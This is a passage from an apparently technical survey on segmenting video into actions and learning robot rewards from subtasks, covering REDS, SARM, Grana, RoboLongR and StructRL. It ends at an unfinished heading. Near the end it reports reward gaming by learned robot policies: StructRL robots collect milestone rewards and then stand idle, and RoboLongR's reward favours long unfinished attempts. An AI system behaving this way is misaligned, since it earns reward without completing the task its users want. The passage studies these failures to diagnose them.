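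Observing someone in a new environment can distinguish a habit from a taste with much less data than observing them further in the old one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that combining several environments can make the reward less ambiguous, although the result assumes that the learner knows how the person plans. For example, a new shop might have two equally long routes, each needing one turn, with only one using the driver's favoured street. A driver for whom the street adds 1.02 to the reward takes that route about 73 per cent of the time, while a driver with only the old habit takes it half the time. We would expect to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct explanation after about 25 trips, compared with 4,000 in the original layout. This works only if the old habit doesn't apply to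 the new trip.

An experimenter could also interrupt somebody halfway through an option. A person who is choosing every step should react at once if the fridge turns out to be full, while one who is following a familiar routine may open the door before noticing. Interruptions could also reveal the rewards inside the option. If the experimenter stops the person at the fridge door and lets them leave the bowl there for a reward of 0, they should almost always put it inside under reward A, half the time under B, and almost never under C. This only works if they make a fresh decision at the door, because a person who resumes the routine will put the bowl inside under all three rewards.

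## Cutting video into actions, and learning rewards from the pieces

Video is the most plentiful record of what people do, but an experimenter can't interrupt somebody who has already been filmed. Before a learner can use a video, a person or program has to mark where one action stops and the next begins. Computer vision researchers call this task temporal action segmentation. A program takes an uncut video, usually several minutes long, and labels every frame from a fixed list. For a video of somebody making coffee, the labels might be "take cup", "pour coffee", "pour milk" and "stir coffee". A new action begins wherever the label changes.

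### How a program labels the frames

Most programs work in two stages, as Ding, Sener and Yao explain in *Temporal Action Segmentation* (2022), a survey of the field. First, an existing network turns each frame into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what is visible and how it is moving. I3D, a common network trained to recognise actions in short clips, takes in 21 frames at a time and produces 2,048 numbers.

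A second model then uses the features to label the frames. It needs more than one frame at a time, since a hand holding a spoon over a bowl could be filling the bowl or emptying it. In a temporal convolutional network, each layer combines a frame with others further away in time. Several of these networks can be run in a row, with each correcting the labels from the one before. Many newer programs use transformers, which learn which parts of the video to compare.

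These models tend to cut the video too often. If an arm hides the bowl for a second, the label may change and then change back. Researchers discourage this by penalizing sudden label changes during training, or by averaging the label probabilities over neighbouring frames. *Alleviating Over-segmentation Errors by Detecting Action Boundaries* (2020) adds a separate branch to the network that detects only boundaries, and uses them to correct the labels.

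Older methods based on hidden Markov models make the penalty explicit. They look for the labels c and segment lengths ℓ that maximise

Π p(cₙ₊₁ | cₙ) · Π p(ℓₙ | cₙ) · Π p(xₜ | cₙ)

The first product is the probability that each action follows the one before it, the second is the probability of each segment's length, and the third is the probability of the features x in each frame, given the label of its segment. Lengths usually follow a Poisson distribution. If carrying a bowl takes 25 seconds on average, this distribution makes a one-second segment of carrying more than 200 million times less probable than a 25-second one. The program will therefore ignore both brief flickers and real decisions that took a second, unless the frames provide overwhelming evidence for them.

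With full supervision, people label every frame of the training videos. Another method needs less labeling and gives the program only an ordered list of the actions in each video. The program can start by dividing the video evenly among the listed actions, train on that guess, find a better alignment and repeat. Without any action labels, a program can group frames that look similar and occur at similar points, but it usually has to be told that all the videos show the same activity. Researchers score these groups by pairing them with the annotators' labels in whichever way gives the best match. Any groups left over count as background, so if a program finds more actions than the annotators did, the extra ones don't raise its score.

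### What a good frame score can hide

The simplest score is the share of frames with the right label. The edit score compares the order of the segments and ignores their timing. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. The F1 score combines the share of predicted segments that are correct with the share of true segments that the program found. A predicted segment is correct if it overlaps enough with a true segment that has the same label. The overlap is the time the two share divided by the total time they cover together, and F1@50 requires it to be more than 50 per cent.

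Suppose a person fills a bowl for 40 seconds, carries it for 50 and spends 10 putting it in the fridge. One program marks the start of the last step six seconds late. Another finds both boundaries but labels six separate one-second stretches of the carrying as "fill bowl".

| Error | Frames correct | Edit score | F1@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step starts six seconds late | 94% | 100% | 67% |
| Six one-second flickers | 94% | 20% | 22% |

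The late program misses most of the step that matters most to a reward learner, and the other breaks a single walk into seven. Neither fault shows in the frame score, because long actions dominate it. In Breakfast, a collection of 1,712 videos of people making breakfast, frying a pancake takes up 639 times as many frames as taking butter. The same problem appears in Ding and colleagues' results on Breakfast, where a network called MS-TCN++ and the boundary-detecting method both label 67.6 per cent of frames correctly, but their F1@50 scores are 45.9 and 56.1.

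Programs trained on full labels have improved steadily. By 2023, the best F1@50 scores in the survey were 64.6 on Breakfast and 84.7 on GTEA, a set of 28 videos filmed from cameras on people's caps. Wang and Todorovic (2025), in *End-to-End Action Segmentation Transformer*, report better results than earlier methods on both collections and on two other standard ones. They train the feature network along with the rest of the system instead of using fixed features.

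Without labels, boundaries are much harder to find. *ConsensusTAS* (2026) reached an F1@50 of 52.4 on GTEA, on a version of the score that doesn't require naming the actions. On a subset of Assembly101, which shows people taking toy vehicles apart and rebuilding them, it reached 33.5. There it scored 7.3 points higher than a rival method at 50 per cent overlap but 5.0 points lower at 10 per cent. Another unsupervised method, *D-CLOT* (2026), improved F1 on Assembly101 while slightly lowering the share of correct frames.

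A general model can also segment video without extra training. Unmesh, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Action Segmentation*, gave a list of possible actions to models that match pictures to phrases. On GTEA, the method labelled 28 per cent of frames correctly and had an edit score of 51, but its F1@50 was only 5.4. These models compare one picture at a time with a phrase, so the result may not apply to larger models that process whole videos.

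### The annotators choose the level

All of these scores measure agreement with a list of actions that somebody wrote beforehand. The standard lists for three collections look similar in scale:

| Collection | Whole activities | Standard action labels | Average length of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Salads | 1 | 17 | 19 seconds |
| Breakfast | 10 | 48 | 25 seconds |
| Assembly101 | 15 | 202 | 18 seconds |

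But each video could be divided into a different list of actions. Breakfast also has a single label for each whole video, such as "making coffee", which is close to a task-level choice. Assembly101 also has finer labels that describe how hands interact with objects. Its coarse labels divide 4,321 videos into about 104,000 segments, whereas Ding and colleagues list a million, presumably counting the finer labels. That would mean an action every two seconds instead of every 18.

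Papers use "coarse" and "fine" inconsistently, so the words alone don't show how detailed a list of actions is. Unmesh and colleagues call Breakfast's 48 labels fine-grained, while *How Much Temporal Long-Term Context is Needed for Action Segmentation?* (2023) calls Assembly101's 202 labels coarse, although its segments are shorter than Breakfast's. The number of labels reported for a single collection also varies. *Improving Temporal Action Segmentation via Constraint-Aware Decoding* (2026) lists 19 actions in 50 Salads rather than 17, and Ding and colleagues' survey reports 71 labels for GTEA, while Wang and Todorovic report 11.

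Researchers favour the middle level partly for convenience. Ding and colleagues explain that labels for single movements, such as "pick up something", make it harder to model the course of a whole task. That is a good reason to use the middle level in a vision benchmark, but it isn't evidence that the people in the videos made a decision every 20 seconds.

Most evidence on how much people agree about boundaries is indirect. Wang and Todorovic list the "inherent ambiguity of action boundaries" among the difficulties of the task, and some methods in the survey replace sharp boundaries with a gradual change from one label to the next. Unmesh and colleagues point out that one annotator may divide a task by the objects involved and another by the stages of the process. A benchmark usually has one official answer, so a low score could reflect either a mistake or another reasonable division.

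Disagreement about timing matters more at fine levels. If two people place a 25-second segment one second apart, their versions overlap by 92 per cent. For a two-second segment, the overlap is 33 per cent. This is below the 50 per cent that F1@50 requires, so a program that exactly copied one person's segment would be marked wrong when scored against the other's.

### Whether a movement was a choice

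An off-the-shelf classifier that matched the annotators perfectly could still count a reflex as a choice, such as when the pilot described by Steinhardt and Evans hits back. The learner can't correct this error from the video, because it never observes the mental processes that connect rewards to actions.

Recording actions directly doesn't remove the difficulty. For example, suppose a program logs every key-press on a laptop whose owner keeps forgetting passwords. Even with an exact log, a learner might infer that the owner wants to reset passwords. Copying behaviour without inferring a reward doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because imitation from video also depends on recognising what the person did.

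In *One-Shot Observation Learning Using Visual Activity Features*, Pauly, Agboh and colleagues (2018) run a demonstration and a robot's attempt through a network trained to recognise activities. The closer the two sets of features, the higher the reward. Because the reward depends on these features, it may not differ between a level bowl and a tilted one if the network was never trained to distinguish them. Still, the method learned tasks from one demonstration despite changes in the camera angle, objects, background and robot arm.

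One reply to Steinhardt and Evans is that a learner can remain uncertain about whether a movement was chosen. Let q be the probability that it was. Then

P(movement | r) = q · P(movement | chosen, r) + (1 − q) · P(movement | reflex)

Suppose a pilot who wanted to hurt the attacker would choose to hit with probability 0.9, a pilot who didn't would choose to hit with probability 0.1, and a reflex would produce the blow with probability 0.8 in either case. If q = 1, the blow is 9 times as likely from a pilot who wanted to hurt the attacker as from one who didn't, but if q = 0.1, it is only 1.1 times as likely. Including q explicitly is better than using a classifier that implicitly sets it to 1, but the designer still has to estimate q, and psychology experiments on reflexes are a more promising source than the video.

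The objection is also weaker when the goal is a narrow task. Anyone can check whether a robot has opened a door, whatever the person in the demonstration was thinking, so a bad assumption about which movements mattered will tend to show up as a failure. There is no such test for whether a learner has correctly inferred what the pilot values. The three methods below all learn narrow tasks like opening a door, and they differ in who or what cuts the video into actions.

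### Steps that nobody labelled

Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, let a program find the steps. Where Krishnan and colleagues looked for changes in motion, this method looks for changes in the picture:

1. A network trained to recognise objects in photographs turns each frame into about 1.5 million numbers.
2. The program divides each demonstration into a number of segments that the researchers choose, placing the cuts so that the features vary as little as possible within each segment.
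3. It trains a classifier for each step, which scores how much a new frame looks like that step.
4. It adds the scores, ignoring the opening step and giving each later step twice the weight of the one before it.

The cuts in step 2 come from a very simplified version of maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers assumed that any sequence of pictures is physically possible and that each feature varies independently of the other features and of its own past values. If the reward for each step is quadratic, each feature then follows a bell curve within that step, and the video is most probable when the cuts keep the features steady within each step. These assumptions are false for real video, but a more flexible model would have overfitted a dozen demonstrations.

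They tested the method on opening doors and pouring drinks. People marked the true steps for comparison, and the researchers acknowledged that this ground truth was "subjective", because each task can be broken down in several ways. These are the average overlaps with the marked steps:

| | Door, 2 steps | Door, 3 steps | Pouring, 2 steps | Pouring, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cuts in the demonstrations | 53% | 55% | 66% | 53% |
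| The program's cuts in the demonstrations | 76% | 67% | 92% | 59% |
| Step classifiers on new videos | 75% | 54% | 69% | 50% |

When the program split the pouring videos into three steps, its cuts were barely better than random ones. The method detects visible changes, and pouring has only one strong change. With two steps, the program usually cut when the glass was about half full, though the person probably made no decision at that moment. One learned reward also stayed flat while somebody poured, apparently because the clear liquid looked too much like the glass.

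Even so, the door reward was good enough to train a real robot. The robot started from a physical demonstration that succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. It then made 11 rounds of ten attempts, and the learned reward scored its camera images. It learned to open the door consistently, about as fast as it did with a reward from a sensor in the handle. Rewards learned only from videos of human hands also worked. A reward can therefore be useful even when the boundaries between its steps are inaccurate, though this robot was improving a movement that already sometimes worked. A robot starting from nothing would have depended more on the intermediate steps.

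### One reward for each action

In *One-Shot Learning of Multi-Step Tasks from Observation via Activity Localization*, Goo and Niekum (2018) let the user choose the level by providing one demonstration already cut into actions. One demonstration is too little to learn from, so the program looks for the same actions in other, uncut videos.

This requires a classifier that can learn from one example of each action. The researchers train a network on many small classification problems, adjusting its starting values so that a single round of training on a new problem gives good results. The network then trains on the user's demonstration and labels each snippet of the other videos as one of the demonstrated actions, or as none of them if no action matches well enough.

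For each action, another network g looks at pairs of frames from the same video and learns to predict which came later. The reward for one step of the robot's attempt is

Rₜ = g(o₀, oₜ₊₁) − g(o₀, oₜ)

where o₀ is the first frame and oₜ the frame at time t. The robot gains reward when the scene looks further along and loses it when the scene looks less far along. Without discounting, going back and forth earns nothing, as with potential-based shaping.

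In the main experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach an orange target and a green one. The program had 799 videos of the task besides the demonstration. The researchers trained a separate policy for each target and counted an attempt as successful if the arm reached the target and stayed there for more than 32 frames. Each figure comes from 300 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Orange target | Green target |
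|---|---|---|
| The simulator's true reward | 96% | 98% |
| Videos cut at the true boundaries | 79% | 83% |
| Videos cut by the program | 85% | 68% |
| The single demonstration alone | 4% | 7% |
| Uncut videos | 0% | 0% |

The same videos were useless for learning rewards until they were cut into separate actions, by hand or automatically. A likely reason is that the arm could visit the targets in either order. In uncut videos, the arm reaches the orange target late about half the time and early the other half, so a network that learns which frames come later can't learn that reaching orange is progress. In clips of the arm reaching for orange, it always reaches the target at the end. During a run that went to orange and then green, the reward for orange learned from cut videos rose on the way to orange and fell on the way to green, while the one learned from uncut videos followed neither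 part of the task.

In tests on tasks with two targets, the program's labels overlapped with the true ones by 85 per cent on familiar tasks and 69 per cent on new ones. The errors seem not to have hurt results for the orange target, but results for the green target were 15 points lower than with the true boundaries. On real footage of everyday human activities, made by joining clips end to end, the overlap for new activities was only 29 per cent. The researchers did not train a robot from those clips.

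The experiment compares cutting with not cutting at a single level that suits the task, so it doesn't compare levels. The arm only reaches for coloured dots, so it has no real motor skill to learn within each action. If a user had cut the demonstration in the middle of a reach, the program would have been given two rewards for that reach, including one for getting halfway to the dot.

### Matching video to descriptions of subtasks

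With Goo and Niekum's method, somebody has to know which reward applies at each moment. REDS, which Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, infers this from the video. Each frame of its demonstrations has a label for the current subtask, and each subtask has a short description, such as "a robot arm grabbing the door handle". The researchers define a subtask as movement relative to a single object, so opening a door has one subtask for reaching the handle and another for moving the door to its goal position.

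They treat the number of the current subtask as if it were the true reward, so the reward rises by 1 at each boundary. The annotator's choice of level therefore directly affects the reward values. If the kitchen task is divided into filling, carrying and storing, carrying accounts for a third of the total rise. If the annotator splits carrying into three subtasks, it accounts for three fifths.

Pretrained networks turn the images and descriptions into features, and a transformer combines the last few frames. The training minimises the sum of three losses:

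- The first is a distance between the learned reward and the subtask number, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. Because it uses correlation, it ignores the scale of the reward and any constant added to it.
- Another loss, max(0, ε − (later reward − earlier reward)), makes the reward rise within each subtask as well as at the boundaries. It reaches zero once the later frame scores at least ε more than the earlier one.
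- A contrastive loss brings the features of each stretch of video closer to its own description than to the others.

While a robot is learning, REDS picks the subtask description that best matches the recent frames and calculates the reward for that subtask. Expert demonstrations contain no failures, so the researchers also let a robot train on an early version of the reward and added its attempts to the data. A program labels these attempts, and if the match with the current subtask falls below a threshold, it marks that subtask as failed and assigns the rest of the recording to it.

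On eight simulated tasks in Meta-world, a standard set of robot-arm problems, robots learned faster with REDS than with four other learned rewards. On some tasks, such as opening a drawer, they also did better than with the hand-written reward. A real robot then used REDS to learn to attach a leg to a table, which involves picking up the tabletop, pushing it into a corner, picking up the leg, inserting it and screwing it in. After 150 practice attempts, the average number of subtasks it completed rose from 1.10 to 2.45. With VIPER, a reward that doesn't use subtasks, the average rose from 1.10 to 1.25. With DrS, which uses subtasks and had a person identify the current one, it rose from 1.05 to 1.10. Knowing where each subtask began and ended was not enough for DrS, because it gave little reward for progress within a subtask.

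The ablations support this. On two Meta-world tasks, opening a door and opening a drawer, robots did worse when the researchers removed the rise in reward within subtasks or the subtask descriptions, or replaced the correlation-based distance with ordinary regression. Performance also fell sharply when they removed the transformer, which lets REDS compare successive frames. None of these tests changed the number of subtasks or the boundaries between them.

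For the table leg, the distance between REDS and the human labels was 0.07 on new recordings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99. The best alternative had a distance of 0.60, or a correlation of 0.28. But the alternatives had not trained on those labels. Also, a close match shows that REDS learned how the annotators divided the task, which may not be the best way to divide it.

The learned reward also worked on some new tasks. The researchers trained it on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer, then used it with new descriptions, but no new demonstrations, to train robots to close a door and a window. These robots did at least as well as those whose reward had come from the task itself. In another test, REDS learned from videos of one robot arm taking an umbrella out of a stand, then trained a different arm to do it. The new tasks shared movements or objects with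 the old ones, and the two arms were similar, so these results show transfer only between similar cases. The descriptions may have helped by separating "closing" from the particular thing being closed, but no experiment tested a version that divided the tasks differently.

### How a misplaced cut becomes a wrong reward

Suppose a program learns to store leftovers from ten videos, using the step weights of Sermanet and colleagues. Carrying the bowl is the opening step and earns nothing, holding it at the open fridge earns 2, and having it inside earns 4. In three of the videos, the last cut falls too early, so frames with the bowl still at the door have the label "inside". A classifier that reproduces these proportions gives the bowl at the door a score of

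0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6

The robot still gains by putting the bowl in. But if the cut is early in all ten videos, the bowl at the door scores 4 and the robot can stop there. Scattered errors partly average out over many videos, which may be why Goo and Niekum's rewards still worked with noisy labels, but errors with a common cause do not average out. The cut at a half-full glass was an error of this second kind, and a robot using that two-step reward might gain little by filling the glass.

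Ending a clip too late causes a different problem. If the clip for "put the bowl in the fridge" includes the person's walk back to the table, a network that learns the order of frames will rate being near the table as the furthest stage of progress. A robot could then earn the reward by walking to the table with the bowl still in its hands.

REDS can make the same mistake while a robot is practising, by marking a subtask complete too soon. The version trained only on expert demonstrations identified the right subtask with 94 per cent precision in new expert recordings but 71 per cent in flawed attempts. Adding the robot's own attempts to the training data raised precision on flawed attempts to 91 per cent, and robots learned better with this version. When Kim and colleagues lowered the threshold for accepting a subtask as complete, the program counted more failures as successes and the robots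 did worse. Screwing in the table leg remained difficult, because a leg one turn short of tight looks almost the same as a tight one.

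## How finely to divide a task: experiments with robot rewards

REDS builds its reward from subtask numbers. Many other methods learn a progress reward, a score that rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. The simplest way to label the training videos is by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a recording gets 0.5. This needs no annotators, but the same state gets different labels when people work at different speeds. Suppose one person spends the first 20 seconds of a one-minute recording filling a bowl with leftovers, and another spends the first 80 seconds of a two-minute one. The full bowl is labeled 0.33 in the first recording and 0.67 in the second, so a network trained on both gets contradictory labels.

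### Stages instead of the clock

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, met this problem in recordings of people operating two robot arms to fold T-shirts. Flattening a crumpled shirt can take a few movements or many, and a fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8. In their method, annotators mark where each stage starts and ends, and a program calculates α, the average share of a recording that each stage takes up. A frame in stage k then gets the label

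y = α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁ + αₖ·τ

where τ runs from 0 at the start of the stage to 1 at its end. In the leftovers example, filling takes up a third of one recording and two thirds of the other. Its average share is a half, and the full bowl gets 0.5 in both. Within a stage the labels still follow the clock, so a pause in the middle of folding counts as progress.

SARM has two networks. One predicts the current stage from about eight seconds of video, and the other uses that prediction to estimate τ. On new demonstrations, SARM's mean squared error was 0.009, compared with 0.019 for ReWiND, an earlier progress reward without stages, and 0.036 for REDS. These are typical errors of about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison favours SARM because the test labels follow its own rule. But SARM also correctly sorted 35 of 36 attempts by a real robot into successes, partial successes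 and failures, compared with 27 for ReWiND.

The researchers then used these scores to decide which parts of the demonstrations a robot should imitate. An action counted fully if the score rose quickly after it, less if the score rose slowly, and not at all if the score fell. These are the successes out of 12 attempts:

| Training | Starting from a flattened shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
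|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the demonstrations equally | 1 | 0 |
| Imitating only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighting actions by ReWiND's scores | 6 | 3 |
| Weighting actions by SARM's scores | 10 | 8 |

Discarding slow demonstrations helped with folding but not with flattening. SARM's scores helped with both, though with 12 attempts the gap between 3 and 8 successes could partly be luck. SARM differs from ReWiND in both its labels and its separate stage network, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

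The T-shirt data came with a coarse list of five stages, including "fold the T-shirt", and a fine list of eight, which divided the folding into five. A model trained only on coarse labels sorted 32 of the 36 robot attempts correctly, and one trained only on fine labels sorted 20. The difference may not be due to how finely the stages were divided, because the coarse labels covered 500 recordings and the fine labels covered a separate 200. Chen and colleagues attribute the second model's poor results to its smaller and less varied data. The full SARM model trained on both sets of labels and sorted 35 attempts correctly.

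SARM's labels do stay usefully stable when somebody changes the list of stages, because each stage's share of the progress scale follows the average time it takes. Folding takes up 55 per cent of the scale with the coarse list and 54 per cent with the fine one. If every stage had counted equally, dividing the folding into five would have raised its share from 20 to 62.5 per cent.

### Stages that a robot can reuse

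SARM needs new annotations and a new stage network for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stages with 21 kinds of movement, such as pouring and pulling, that recur across tasks. These covered more than 90 per cent of 200 hours of robot recordings. One network recognises the current movement, and another uses that movement and the name of the task to estimate how much of the task remains.

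The labels in SARM2 go back to the clock. At step t of a recording with T steps, the target is

−(T − t)/T

which is the elapsed share of the recording minus 1. The full bowl would again get two different labels, −0.67 and −0.33. SARM2 therefore tests whether knowing the current movement helps a network even when nobody has corrected the labels. On ten tasks, the mean squared error was 0.034 without that information and 0.026 with it. It fell to 0.020 when different groups of movements could also use different parts of the network.

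The researchers compared SARM2 with Robometer, a model trained on a million robot recordings that scores progress on any task described in words. They found that the scores from Robometer and a similar model, TOPReward, were too coarse to guide individual steps and too high for failed attempts. On five familiar kinds of task, the two models' errors were four to six times as large as SARM2's. Extra training on the ten tasks brought Robometer close to ReWiND.

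In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe subtasks in ordinary language, so the list can change from task to task without a change to the network. Their vision-language model looks at the video and a list of subtasks, picks the one that is unfinished, and estimates progress on it. Progress on the whole task is

P = (k + p) / K

where k is the number of finished subtasks, p is progress on the current one, and K is the number on the list. In one task, a robot assembles a model aeroplane in nine subtasks. With six finished and the seventh half done, P is 6.5/9.

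The training labels also allow for setbacks. Annotators mark the ends of subtasks and any stretches where the robot was clumsy or lost progress. Labeled progress rises 20 times as fast during normal work as during clumsy work, and falls to zero for the current subtask if the robot has to start it again. In one recording, the robot dropped a screw after about eight seconds of the seventh subtask. It then took a drill to the empty hole before going back for the screw. The label fell from almost 6.9/9 to 6/9 and stayed there for 19 seconds, until the robot began to recover. Labels based on elapsed time would have counted all of this as progress.

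Cao and colleagues first trained Grana on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapted it to longer ones with 15 or 100 labelled recordings. These are the typical errors on two assembly tasks, measured in subtasks:

| Task and labelled recordings | Grana | Grana without the 200 tasks | SARM2 | Robometer | SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, 15 | 0.308 | 0.382 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.747 |
| Aeroplane, 100 | 0.262 | 0.311 | 0.461 | 0.487 | 0.485 |
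| Toy car, 15 | 0.394 | 0.502 | 0.629 | 0.658 | 1.124 |
| Toy car, 100 | 0.319 | 0.445 | 0.472 | 0.549 | 0.539 |

Robometer did about as well here as SARM2 with 15 recordings, which is hard to reconcile with the SARM2 researchers' view that Robometer is much too coarse. Each group tested the models on its own tasks and against its own kind of label, so the rankings from one group's tests may not apply to the other's.

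The clearest evidence for dividing the task comes from an ablation on the aeroplane task. The same base model either estimated progress on the whole task directly or picked a subtask first. Picking a subtask reduced the error from 0.462 to 0.382 with 15 recordings, and from 0.359 to 0.311 with 100. The same procedure helped GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on the toy car without extra training. Its error fell from 1.578 to 0.524, and it picked the right subtask 87 per cent of the time. A much smaller model picked correctly only 25 per cent of the time, and its error was still 3.068.

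Robots also learned more from recordings weighted by Grana's scores. In a first round of training, they assembled each toy in 7 of 12 attempts, compared with 5 when they imitated every action equally. In a second round, weighting raised the number of successes from 6 to 9 for the aeroplane and from 5 to 8 for the car. Each gap is only two or three attempts, but all four favour the weighted recordings. Grana could also help a robot without retraining it. Whenever progress on a toy tractor stalled, the robot stopped to compare possible next movements. It finished 9 of 10 assemblies this way, compared with 2 of 10 without this help.

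These experiments compare dividing a task with not dividing it, so they don't show how many parts are best. In Grana, the person who writes the list chooses the number of parts. Every part counts equally, so splitting a subtask raises its share of the total, as it does in REDS. Cao and colleagues say that their score measures progress relative to the user's list, and they don't compare different lists for the same task.

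### Rewards that depend on the order of steps

Grana's formula assumes that the earlier subtasks are finished, but a picture may not show whether they are. For example, a closed drawer looks the same whether the object is inside or not. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLongR*, trained a progress reward with a memory of the whole attempt, so its score for a closed drawer can depend on what happened before. The memory has the same purpose as the list of completed subgoals in Krishnan and colleagues' method, but a network learns what to store.

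Successful demonstrations rarely show steps in the wrong order, so the program has to create examples by cutting a demonstration into segments and swapping two neighbouring ones. The drawer then opens, closes, and only afterwards receives the object. Frames before the swap keep their labels, and all later frames get 0. The first cuts divide each recording evenly. After a round of training, the program cuts again wherever its predicted progress curve bends sharply. This gives four to six segments on average, depending on the kind of task, and they needn't match steps a person would name.

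The researchers tested RoboLongR on 18 simulated tasks that were not in the reward's training data. Robots that had only imitated 20 demonstrations of a task succeeded 7.8 per cent of the time. After practising with the reward, they succeeded 31.8 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent for ReWiND. The gain over ReWiND was 14.2 percentage points on the nine tasks with strong physical prerequisites, such as putting an item in a drawer, but only 4.2 points on the nine with a flexible order, such as setting a table. This is what one would expect if order explained the difference, although the two groups of tasks also need different movements.

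Removing the swapped examples reduced success to 24.3 per cent, the largest drop in the ablations. Removing the memory reduced it to 28.9 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers paired 180 correct demonstrations with versions in the wrong order. RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher score 90 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for ReWiND, which is little better than guessing. Yet the two had almost the same error on the correct demonstrations, 0.023 and 0.021. A low error on successful recordings therefore doesn't show that a reward can detect a skipped step, although researchers usually compare progress rewards by this error.

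In one ablation, the program swapped coarse steps such as reaching, grasping and placing instead of its own segments, and success fell from 31.8 to 29.8 per cent. The drop is small, and the ablation changed where the cuts fell as well as how many there were. On a real robot, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts at four tasks, and ReWiND in 10.

The swaps assume that the demonstrated order is the only right one. Somebody who puts out the forks before the plates has still set the table, but a recording swapped that way would teach the network to give it a score of 0. A second weakness is that the robot's reward at every step is the progress score itself, not the change in the score. With the discount of 0.99 used in these experiments, a robot that stays at a score of 0.9 for 500 steps collects about 89 in total. One that finishes on the next step collects about 1, because the attempt ends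 and there is no bonus for success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour long, unfinished attempts. The program lowers the scores after three high-scoring failures in a row, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

### From no milestones to 52

*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how finely to divide a task. The researchers used GR00T-N1.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. It had already learned from demonstrations of 16 simulated kitchen tasks, including delivering a straw, loading a dishwasher and storing leftovers. The researchers then let it practise and rewarded it for completing parts of each task.

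A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the instruction for each task and divided it into subtasks in a required order, with some that the robot could do in any order. A fixed set of rules turned each subtask into a check on the state of the simulator, such as whether the chicken is inside the bowl. Completing a subtask earns

β / (1 + T/D)

where T is the time since the last rewarded subtask and D is the average time that the subtask took in the demonstrations. With β = 0.6, a robot that works at the demonstrators' pace earns 0.3 for a subtask, and one that takes twice as long earns 0.2. It can earn each reward only once, and only after completing everything that has to come first. Finishing the whole task earns 2.

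When tasks had an average of about 2.4 subtasks, practice raised the success rate from 38.6 to 49.1 per cent. The best of three competing methods reached 41.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from rewarding subtasks at all. In an ablation, a fixed reward for each subtask raised success from 41.3 to 47.4 per cent. Adjusting the rewards for speed added 0.5 percentage points, and withholding them for steps in the wrong order added another 1.3.

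For the main comparison, the researchers trained a separate policy at each of eight levels of detail. Each level kept the earlier milestones and added finer ones. They also dropped the usual requirement that a milestone must be a meaningful step towards the goal, so that the language model could divide the movements as finely as possible. The second column shows what earned a reward in the leftovers task:

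| Average milestones per task | Milestones for storing leftovers | Success on all 16 tasks | Success on the 8 longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only the finished task | 40.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | Chicken in bowl | 45.9% | 32.2% |
| 2.5 | Also vegetable in bowl, bowl in fridge | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 5 | Also grasping the chicken, the vegetable and the bowl | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| 10 | Also approaching, lifting and carrying them | 46.6% | 34.1% |
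| 14 | Also closing the gripper, hovering over the bowl and similar checks | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| 29 | Five or six checks for each of the six main milestones | 43.6% | 30.1% |
| 52 | Ten or eleven checks for each | 37.6% | 26.9% |

Even a single milestone helped a lot. The results for 2.5 and 5 milestones are too close to tell which is better, since repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by about a point, and training the policy again might change the result by more. The decline beyond 5 milestones is much larger than the variation between evaluations. With 52 milestones, the robot performed about as well after practice as before.

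Too many milestones reduced success on both short and long tasks. Between no milestones and 52, success fell from about 55 to 48 per cent on the eight shortest tasks but rose slightly on the eight longest. Relative to peak success, however, the longer tasks fell further, by 28 per cent compared with 18 per cent for the shorter ones.

This experiment varied only how often the robot was rewarded and which events earned a reward. At every level the robot chose 16 motor commands at a time, so what counted as one action stayed the same.

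### Too early and too much

Yin and colleagues found two causes of the decline. Adding finer milestones gives the robot some rewards before it has achieved anything useful and increases the total reward for unfinished work. They tested each cause while keeping the number and order of milestones fixed.

To test the timing, they took the version with five milestones per task (80 in total) and moved 78 of them earlier in the same movement. For example, the robot earned the reward for grasping a straw before it had completed the grasp. The rewards came about three decisions earlier on average, and success fell from 50.4 to 47.4 per cent. A hand close to a straw may be about to grasp it or knock it over, so rewarding that position also rewards some failures.

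To test the other cause, they capped the total reward that a robot could earn from milestones in the version with 14 per task. Success rose from 44.1 to 47.7 per cent, closing more than half of the gap to the best version. Without a cap, the reward for milestones soon exceeds the reward for finishing the task as the number of milestones grows. At the demonstrators' pace, a robot earns 1.5 from five milestones and 15.6 from 52, compared with 2 for finishing. With 52 milestones, a robot that reaches all of them but fails to finish therefore earns 89 per cent of the available reward.

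Some robots collected the intermediate rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. The adjustment for speed discourages a robot from delaying its next milestone, but it can't prevent idling once the robot has collected the rewards. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents the loops that the shaping theorem addresses. But the robot keeps these rewards whatever it does next, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged.

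The two experiments don't fully separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the reward design. Using 14 milestones can work much better when their total reward is capped, and choosing their timing carefully as well might close the rest of the gap. Nobody tested both corrections together, or either of them with 52 milestones, so the best number of milestones could be different under another reward rule.

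### Milestones written by a language model

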